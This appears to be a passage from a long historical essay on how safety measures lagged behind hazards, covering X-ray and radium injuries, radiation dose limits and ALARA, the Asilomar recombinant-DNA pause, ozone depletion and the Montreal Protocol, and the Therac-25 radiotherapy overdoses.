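Cancer can start from a single cell that survives with damaged DNA. A bigger dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, extra cases of leukaemia began to appear about two years after the bombing, while most other cancers took ten years or more. Damage to sperm or eggs might not show until the next generation. In 1927 Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies. However, researchers have found no clear excess of inherited disease in the children of the bomb survivors.

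A burned hand was easy to connect with the X-ray tube it had been near. A tumour caused by radiation is harder to trace because it looks like any other tumour, and about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*.

A rough calculation shows how well such deaths are hidden. The sievert is the modern unit of dose, adjusted for how much harm each type of radiation does, and natural sources give the average person about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert (2.4 mSv) a year. A common estimate is that one sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, then

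extra deaths = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

About 2,000 of these people would die of solid cancers without the radiation, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 40. The group would need about 2.6 million people for the extra deaths to be even twice the chance variation.

### Warnings about burns

The first reports of injury came in 1896, when Thomas Edison, Nikola Tesla and others noticed damage to eyes and skin, according to Lambert's *Radiation*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories. The physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately held his little finger in an X-ray beam over several days, injured it badly and warned others to be careful. Some doctors still attributed the injuries to static electricity or to unusual sensitivity in some patients. Edison's assistant, Clarence Dally, had worked with X-rays from the start. He developed severe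 burns, lost an arm and died in 1904.

By then William Rollins, a Boston dentist with a medical degree, was publishing the first serious advice on protection. He wrote more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904, urging doctors to enclose the tube, narrow the beam and use as little exposure as possible. He judged an enclosure safe if a photographic plate left outside it for seven minutes did not fog. His animal experiments suggested that X-rays could harm a fetus, and he warned against using them on pregnant women. Few doctors listened, and many still checked a tube by looking at the bones of their own hand on the screen, a habit the German radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg called dangerous in 1903.

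When the early cancers appeared, it was reasonable to think that precautions against burns would prevent cancer too. In 1902 a Hamburg doctor described a skin cancer on the hand of an X-ray technician, which had grown in skin already damaged by radiation. Reports of leukaemia in radiation workers in 1911 suggested that avoiding burns might not be enough, but there were only a handful of cases.

Germany's radiological society published the first set of protection rules in 1913, and Britain's Roentgen Society called for uniform precautions in 1915, but neither could force anyone to comply. In March 1921 the London radiologist Ironside Bruce died of a blood disease that his colleagues blamed on X-rays, and newspapers began to question whether hospitals shielded their tubes properly. The Roentgen Society's journal mocked the newspapers for this, but a new British committee issued detailed recommendations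 that July. The committee specified thicknesses of lead and limited X-ray staff to seven hours a day, with two half-days off each week and a month's holiday a year, preferably spent outdoors. The lead and shorter hours would reduce exposure to radiation, though fresh air would give no protection.

These recommendations probably saved lives. Richard Doll, Amy Berrington and other Oxford epidemiologists traced deaths among British radiologists over a century. Those who had joined a radiological society before 1921 died of cancer 75% more often than other doctors, while those who joined later had about the same overall rate. Better equipment also helped, especially the tube William Coolidge invented in 1913, which made exposures much shorter. The protection was still incomplete. Within the later group, radiologists who had joined more than 40 years earlier had 41% more cancer deaths than expected,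 and only those who joined after 1954 had no excess. Nobody could have known this in 1921, because most of the deaths had not happened yet.

### The dial painters

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, both burned their skin by carrying samples in their pockets. Doctors found that radium could kill tumours, and the public mistook it for a general tonic. Customers bought about 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a radium drink, between 1925 and 1930. The industrialist Eben Byers drank about 1,000 of them and died of radiation disease.

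Factories also mixed radium into paint that glowed in the dark. Young women in New Jersey and elsewhere painted it onto watch and instrument dials, pointing their brushes with their lips to work faster. They swallowed a little radium each time. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores some of it in bone, so the radium kept giving off radiation inside the women for years after they left the job.

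In 1924 Theodore Blum, a New York dentist, described a disease of the jawbone in former dial painters and called it "radium jaw". Lambert says that Blum blamed phosphorus, which fits badly with the name. Harrison Martland, a New Jersey pathologist, began a study the next year and traced the damage to radium. Researchers eventually counted 55 bone sarcomas, a rare cancer, among nearly 3,000 of the women, when one or two would have been normal. As with the limb deformities from thalidomide, the rarity of the disease revealed the cause. Martland might never have noticed 55 extra cases of a common disease such as breast cancer.

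The women's injuries led to a safety standard for later workers. By 1941 American scientists had measured the radium in 27 people. Those carrying more than about a microgram were injured, and those with less than half a microgram seemed well, so the scientists set the limit at 0.1 microgram. The margin was sensible, but the scientists were assuming that the people who seemed well would not fall ill later.

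### A unit before a limit

The British committee of 1921 limited hours and specified lead because it could measure both. It set no limit on dose, since radiologists in different hospitals had no common way to say how much radiation a person had received.

The best measure they had was the skin erythema dose, the amount that would just redden the skin. It varied from person to person and with the type of X-ray, and the redness appeared only days afterwards. In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller, an American physicist, looked at technicians who worked behind good shielding and seemed healthy, and proposed that nobody receive more than a hundredth of an erythema dose in a month. Lambert converts this to roughly 700 mSv a year, 35 times the present international limit. Mutscheller's method could detect burns and anaemia but not a cancer that would appear 20 years later.

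Physicists solved the measurement problem by using the electric charge that X-rays produce in air. X-rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and an instrument can collect and measure the charge from a known volume. In 1928 an international congress of radiology in Stockholm adopted a unit based on this charge, the roentgen. The same congress set up the committee that became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The committee's first advice relied heavily on the British recommendations, an example of Malone's point that earlier work often foreshadowed the international initiatives.

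After the roentgen was defined, laboratories still had to build instruments that gave matching readings. The biographical article *Lauriston Taylor* quotes a tribute crediting Taylor, an American physicist, with doing more than anyone to make the roentgen the same quantity in Washington, London and Paris. Six years after adopting the unit, the international committee could state a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.2 roentgen a day. American advisers chose half that amount, a decision the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates to 1936. The Manhattan Project used their figure while building the atomic bomb.

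The annual doses below are approximate. They count one roentgen as 10 mSv and a working year as 250 days or 50 weeks.

| Year | Recommended limit for workers | mSv per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | One hundredth of an erythema dose a month (Mutscheller) | 700 |
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day (international) | 500 |
| 1936 | 0.1 roentgen a day (United States) | 250 |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgen a week (international) | 150 |
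| 1958 | 5 rem a year, in the unit of the time (international) | 50 |
| 1990 | 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years (international) | 20 |

### From a safe dose to the lowest reasonable dose

A tolerance dose made sense only if the body could take that much without harm. Muller's experiments on fruit flies raised doubts about this, because mutations increased in proportion to the dose with no sign of a safe level. In 1949 American, British and Canadian advisers met in Canada and concluded that any exposure might carry some risk. By 1954 the ICRP was advising that no dose above the natural background could be called absolutely safe.

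Without a safe level, a dose limit marks the most risk that a worker should have to accept, rather than the point where harm begins. The ICRP therefore told employers to keep doses down even below the limit. Its wording changed several times before settling on "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, in the 1970s. In 1977 it listed ALARA alongside two other principles, that every use of radiation must do more good than harm and that nobody's dose may exceed the limit.

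Evidence that small doses of radiation cause cancer came from studies of children, who rarely get cancer otherwise. In the 1950s the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart asked mothers of children who had died of cancer, and mothers of healthy children, about their pregnancies. The mothers whose children had died were more likely to remember having X-rays while pregnant. Critics objected that grieving mothers search their memories harder. In 1962 the American epidemiologist Brian MacMahon avoided this problem by using hospital records made before any child fell ill, and found about 40% more cancer deaths among children whose mothers had been X-rayed. Doctors generally accepted the link only in the 1970s, some 70 years after Rollins's warning. Doll later estimated that these X-rays had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or roughly 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

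Estimates of the risk to adults also rose. In 1990 the ICRP put the risk of cancer at four to five times its 1977 figure, partly because researchers had corrected their estimates of the bomb survivors' doses and partly because the survivors, exposed 45 years earlier, had grown old enough for more of the cancers to appear.

American regulators never adopted the stricter limit that followed and kept theirs at 50 mSv. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop ALARA, the rule that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The Energy Department had already dropped it for its own reactors. The commission argues that the word "reasonably" gives operators no clear point at which to stop spending, and it wants fixed precautions that tighten as doses approach the limit.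 People living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses as a result, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). The American Institute of Physics reported that final rules were due in November.

The commission has a point about vagueness, since operators differ widely in what they will pay to avoid the same dose. But it also proposes to keep assuming that risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. On that assumption, and using the 5% estimate, a worker who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would have an extra 10% risk of fatal cancer. Hardly anyone receives that much, partly because of ALARA.

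### X-rays in the shoe shop

X-ray machines for fitting shoes came into wide use after the warnings. The customer, often a child, stood with their feet in a wooden cabinet and looked down through a viewer at the bones inside the new shoes. An inventor showed one to American shoe retailers in 1920, 16 years after Dally's death. Shops eventually bought about 10,000 in the United States and 3,000 in Britain. Lambert thinks the machines did little except amuse the children.

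Scientists first tested shoe-fitting X-ray machines properly in 1948. They found that the American ones gave the feet an average dose of about 130 mSv in a 20-second viewing. Feet are less sensitive to radiation than most of the body, but radiation also leaked towards the sales staff, who stood beside the machine all day. Retailers replied that badly fitting shoes did more harm. In 1957, Pennsylvania became the first American state to ban the machines. West Germany banned its last ones in 1973, and Switzerland did so in 1989.

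No regulation covered shoe-fitting X-ray machines when they appeared. Radiologists had written the early recommendations for one another, and shoe salesmen had no reason to read them. The number of victims is unknown because shops kept no record of whose feet they X-rayed.

### The length of the lag

The evident date for radiation is 1896 to 1904, from the first reported injuries to Dally's death.

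| Later milestone | Date | Years from 1896 | Years from 1904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary rules (Germany) | 1913 | 17 | 9 |
| First effective measure (British recommendations) | 1921 | 25 | 17 |
| Agreed unit of dose | 1928 | 32 | 24 |
| First international dose limit | 1934 | 38 | 30 |
| First binding national rules (Sweden and Germany) | 1941 | 45 | 37 |
| Mature practice | about 1977 | 81 | 73 |

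The effective measure came 20 years before the binding rules, whereas with steamboats the rules came first. Radiologists acted before they were required to because they were protecting themselves and had watched colleagues lose fingers. Shoppers, patients and dial painters had to wait for others to act.

The burns were a very clear early warning, but they did not lead people to prepare for the cancers. They may even have misled people, because the problem looked solved once shielding had stopped the burns. The shielding also prevented many cancers that its designers had not foreseen, but it left doses high enough to cause others. Preparing for those would have meant recording the doses healthy people received and tracking their health for decades, which hardly anyone did before the atomic bombs. Patients waited longest for protection, as Britain's first regulations on their doses date from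 1988, 84 years after Rollins had asked doctors to use as little radiation as they could.

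## Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer: acting before mass harm

In the summer of 1974, two groups of scientists warned of harm that nobody had yet seen, whereas the early radiologists had injured colleagues to point to. On 28 June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland wrote in *Nature* that the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Four weeks later Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments on genes. The experiments stopped at once, and the epidemic the biologists feared has never appeared. The chemists were right, but a treaty to limit the gases took 13 years.

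### Splicing genes

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources. The method relies on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at a particular short sequence. The enzyme EcoRI cuts at GAATTC and leaves each piece with a short single-stranded end, AATT, which can pair with the same end on any other piece cut by EcoRI. Another enzyme then seals the join. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California used this method to add genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have a billion descendants after ten hours, each carrying the added genes.

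The alarm had started two years earlier, over a plan by Berg's laboratory at Stanford to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard of the plan in the summer of 1971 and telephoned Berg to object. Biologists at the time often drew up liquids by sucking on a glass tube, so a worker might swallow the bacteria. The bacteria might settle in the gut, spread to other people and carry the virus's genes into human cells. Any cancers might take decades to appear, as they had in the dial painters. Each step was speculative, but nobody knew how unlikely it was, and Berg dropped that part of the work.

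### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Cohen and Boyer's method was so easy that one laboratory's restraint no longer made much difference. Scientists who heard about it at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its letter on 26 July 1974. The letter asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. It urged caution with other animal DNA but did not restrict most of biology. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows everybody complied. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response "remarkably swift", and it was certainly faster than the response to boilers or X-rays.

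The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide how the experiments could resume. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a scientist whose experiment made a technician ill could face a ruinous lawsuit. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and all but a few of those present voted for it the next day. Under it, experiments that seemed riskier would need more containment, and scientists would not yet do the most dangerous ones.

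The published version, *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), notes that nobody had yet found a practical application for the technique. This made restraint easier, because no company was impatient to sell a recombinant product the way Merrell had been to sell thalidomide.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the biological research in the United States, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment.

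| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Restricted access and care to avoid airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air flowing inward, and ventilated safety cabinets |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, and a change of clothes and a shower on leaving |

The guidelines turned Brenner's idea into a second scale, based on how poorly the bacteria survived outside the laboratory. EK2 experiments required a strain of *E. coli* of which fewer than one in 100 million would survive there. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred the first such strain, which could not tolerate bile and needed nutrients that the gut does not supply. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so if someone swallowed it, about ten might survive. Copying random pieces of monkey or human DNA required an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory, or an even safer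 strain in a P3 one. The guidelines also banned some experiments outright, including releasing modified organisms outdoors.

NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke these guidelines, so they count as the first binding rules, five years after Pollack's telephone call. But they did not bind private companies, and some towns wanted further regulation. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 while a panel of residents heard evidence. In February 1977 the council let the experiments go ahead under a local law that also covered companies.

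### Foresight or needless delay?

Evidence that the danger was small began to accumulate almost at once. The standard laboratory strain, K-12, had been growing in dishes since the 1920s and was badly adapted to life in a gut. In 1975 British researchers reported that volunteers who drank it cleared it within days. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that adding genes to K-12 was very unlikely to turn it into a germ that could cause an epidemic. That same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene could seldom make the gene's product.

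NIH also tested the feared accident directly by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12 and feeding the bacteria to mice. None of the mice became infected. Some versions infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. NIH eased its guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most recombinant experiments were exempt from them.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake. He thought scientists had frightened the public about a danger for which they had no evidence, and then had to work under the resulting rules. The rules did hinder some research. In September 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to fly to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, to try to copy the human insulin gene. After weeks of work in protective clothing, the team found that, because of contamination, it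 had copied the rat gene again. Meanwhile, the Californian company Genentech had made human insulin using a gene it built from chemicals, which was not subject to the strictest rules.

Berg defended the halt for the rest of his life. It was short, covered only some experiments, and came when nobody knew whether they were dangerous. Congress debated about a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, and Berg thought the halt had earned the public trust that kept a rigid law from passing.

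No recombinant experiment is known to have caused an outbreak, but that doesn't settle this argument, because we would expect the same record whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. The halt is easy to defend, since it delayed a few kinds of experiment by seven months to avoid harm that might have been irreversible. The 1976 guidelines are harder to defend. Few of the scientists at Asilomar were experts on infection, and the experts who met at Falmouth could have told them much the same thing two years earlier. The guidelines also delayed the mouse experiment, the test that did the most to justify relaxing them, because it had to wait for a P4 laboratory. A local father also sued to stop the experiment. Even so, officials loosened the rules within about two years of the Falmouth meeting, far less time than the owners of old, ineffective drugs had held off the FDA.

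Other critics thought the Asilomar conference had not gone far enough. The organisers restricted the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons, the alteration of human genes and the question of who would profit. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics. The fear of making a more dangerous germ also had some basis. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to sterilise mice reported that adding one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, had made it kill mice that were normally resistant and some that had been vaccinated.

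### How chlorine destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a safety measure. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and solvents. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also meant nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them.

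Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases went. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere, at heights where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys ozone (O₃) in a cycle of two reactions. The first destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. Molina and Rowland estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removed it. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would lead to more cancers.

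Nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The prediction rested on laboratory chemistry and on the British scientist James Lovelock's finding of CFCs in the air far out over the Atlantic. The forecasts also changed as chemists measured the reactions again, so opponents of regulation could fairly say that the science was unsettled. Academy committees put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

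### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Americans started buying fewer aerosols soon after the news reports, before any law required it. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and Sweden and the United States passed national bans in 1978, with exceptions for some essential uses. The change was cheap because manufacturers could use propane or butane to push out the spray, or fit a pump.

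Refrigerators and foam were harder to change. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but argued that no such evidence existed. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Other uses grew, and by the mid-1980s world production was again close to its 1974 peak.

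Governments signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. According to the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, the convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem and provided a framework for research and observation. It set no limits on CFCs. Eight weeks later, on 16 May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was collapsing every spring. Their report came too late to have prompted the convention, although AI Impacts lists the convention among the discovery's results. Farman's team had sent the paper to the journal the previous December, but the negotiators do not appear to have known of it.

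The average October ozone level over Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. One hundred units are equivalent to a layer of pure ozone a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure and 0°C. A NASA satellite had also recorded the fall, but its software flagged such low readings as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

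No forecast had included a hole over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, explains that a ring of winter winds traps very cold air there, so thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that sunlight can split, and ozone loss speeds up when the sun returns in spring.

On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, governments agreed to freeze CFC use and then halve it by the end of the century. The ozone hole had alarmed people, but its cause was still in dispute, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately kept it out of the talks. On the day of the signing, a NASA aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and found chlorine monoxide (ClO) rising sharply just where ozone fell. This was the strongest evidence that chlorine was to blame, but it came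 too late for the negotiators, who acted mainly on the theory of 1974.

Economic incentives in the United States helped bring about limits on CFCs. Government analysts estimated that the benefits to the country from fewer skin cancers would be more than a hundred times the cost of the limits. The main industry group had accepted the idea of an international limit in 1986, partly because American companies preferred it to another ban that bound only them. DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes. It still resisted a full phase-out until March 1988, when an expert panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. Nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

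### Damage already in the air

Halving production would not have been enough, because CFCs build up. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC, sunlight destroys 1% of it a year, and people release 5 units a year. These proportions are roughly right for CFC-12, one of the commonest types, in the mid-1980s. The stock grows by 4 units in the first year. If people halve their releases to 2.5 units, it still grows by 1.5. It starts to shrink only when they release less than 1 unit, a cut of more than 80%. If they stop completely, the share that remains after *t* years is

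e^(−t/100)

and half is still there after 69 years.

Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to end production of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Developing countries had until 2010, and rich countries gave them money to help them change. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

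| Later milestone | Date | Years from the prediction (1974) | Years from the ozone hole paper (1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding rule, in one state (Oregon) | 1975 | 1 | – |
| First national bans on CFC aerosols | 1978 | 4 | – |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 13 | 2 |
| End of CFC production in rich countries | 1996 | 22 | 11 |
| Peak of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica | about 2000 | 26 | 15 |
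| Antarctic ozone back to its 1980 level | about 2066 or later | 92 | 81 |

The first rule came quickly, but the ozone layer is expected to take at least 79 years from the signing of the Montreal Protocol to recover. Anyone who had waited for the ozone hole to appear before starting work would have lost up to 11 years, during which factories added millions of tonnes of CFCs to the air.

The 2066 date for Antarctic recovery comes from the 2022 scientific assessment. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports the assessment's other dates as 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world. The executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already in print, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Recent estimates for the Antarctic are slightly later, and Cassella (2026), in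 *NASA Confirms*, puts the recovery in the 2070s.

Progress is hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusually strong polar winds caused most of the difference. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000. The latest hole averaged 9.6 million square miles. NASA scientist Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

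An exemption in the treaty may lengthen the wait. The treaty exempted CFCs and similar substances used as ingredients for other chemicals, because its drafters thought that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a *Nature Communications* study which found that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. Leakage at that rate would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The official date is 2040. The study's date is probably later because it measures recovery by the amount of chlorine in the air, which will take longer than ozone to return to its 1980 level.

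Industry replaced CFCs first with chemicals that deplete ozone less and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete it but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments agreed that year to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades, and world production peaked in 2023.

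### What made early action possible

Both warnings reached a small number of people who could act on them. In 1974 perhaps a few dozen laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and most of them depended on a few public funders. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The biologists were asking fellow biologists to stop their own experiments, while Molina and Rowland could only try to persuade consumers, companies and governments. This partly explains why the CFC warning took so much longer to have its full effect.

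Substitutes also let people keep most of what they wanted. Biologists could use weakened bacteria and run safer experiments, and households could use pump sprays instead of aerosols. Companies resisted for another decade where there was no ready replacement, as in refrigeration.

Researchers could also measure progress, by counting surviving bacteria and by tracking both ozone and the gases that destroy it. In 2018 this monitoring revealed that somebody was again releasing CFC-11. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree on arrangements for new stations.

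Some of this was good judgement. Berg stopped an experiment his laboratory wanted to do, and the diplomats at Montreal wrote a treaty they could tighten without starting again. Much of the rest was luck. K-12 happened to be a weak strain of bacteria. Chemists understood how ozone breaks down partly because of an earlier argument about whether supersonic airliners would damage it. The British had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since 1957, long before anyone suspected a hole. The greatest luck may have been that industry chose chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine, which is far more destructive to ozone. He estimated that the ozone hole would then have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before anyone was ready to deal with it.

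## Software that controls dangerous machines

The biologists and chemists who acted early had each identified a particular danger and could say what would reduce it. Engineers who put computers in charge of dangerous machines had a harder task, because a program can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. Nancy Leveson, an American computer scientist, thought these engineers were repeating the history of high-pressure steam engines. She made the comparison in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 conference talk published in 1994 and reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021.

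### Leveson's comparison with steam

Leveson argues that inventors can spread a useful technology before anyone understands how it fails, and that accidents continue until the science catches up. Steam engines improved quickly after 1800, but knowledge of boilers did not keep pace. She saw the same gap between computer hardware and the methods people used to write software.

| Steam | Software | Leveson's advice |
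|---|---|---|
| Boilers improved more slowly than engines | Programming methods improve more slowly than hardware | Keep programs simple and keep hardware backups |
| Few people knew why boilers burst | Few people test whether programming methods work | Run experiments on the methods |
| Safety devices rested on poor theories | So do some protections against software errors | Study why programmers make mistakes |
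| Operators took the blame | Operators still do | Bring experts on human error into the design |
| Many engineers lacked training | Anyone may program a dangerous machine | Set minimum levels of competence |

Leveson's example of simplicity was a computer system for shutting down a Canadian nuclear reactor. It had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. The system planned for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and mixed the shutdown functions with ordinary control. Sizewell B opened in 1995 and has had no known accident caused by this software. But it also has a separate shutdown system that does not rely on computers, the kind of backup Leveson recommended.

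Leveson did not want to hold the technology back. James Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high-voltage electricity, but they only delayed these technologies. Watt sold low-pressure engines and Edison sold low-voltage electricity, so rivals could dismiss their warnings as salesmanship. Leveson preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, the physicist who later burned his finger with X-rays. Thomson accepted high voltage and worked on safety devices for it.

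Leveson was wary of badly written standards too. British rules of the 1890s required more insulation than electric wiring needed, and critics blamed them for its slow adoption. A standard that names a programming method can also go out of date, or lead companies to do only what it requires. She wanted standards to state what a method must achieve and to make competent people responsible for choosing the method.

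The steamboat record only partly fits her argument. Mechanics with no good theory of boilers made most of the early improvements, while the best research of the time reached few steamboat engineers. Science can shorten a safety lag only if it reaches the people who build and run the machines.

### Six overdoses

The best-known software accidents of the period involved the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. They gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. (The steam-engine paper says seven, but the detailed investigation documents six.)

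The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter then evened out and greatly weakened the rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

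An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of older programs. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not justify the figure.

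| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Skin ulcer and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
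| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April |

A typical treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, went back to change it to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software detected changes only during the first part of that time, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It also showed too low a dose because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. In March the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she did after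 the machine's many harmless pauses. The beam hit the patient a second time as he was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. While the operator prepared a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable if the result was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. Nobody has established which faults caused the first three overdoses.

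The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same editing fault that killed the Tyler patients. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students corrected their typing in unusual ways that triggered the fault, but hardware interlocks stopped the beam and nobody was hurt. This is strong evidence that the interlocks mattered more than the quality of the code.

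### "Impossible"

AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused the injuries. In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta clinic, asked whether the beam could reach a patient without being spread out first, and the company's engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It then claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima believed this figure, which was one reason they did not suspect the machine when their first patient was burned.

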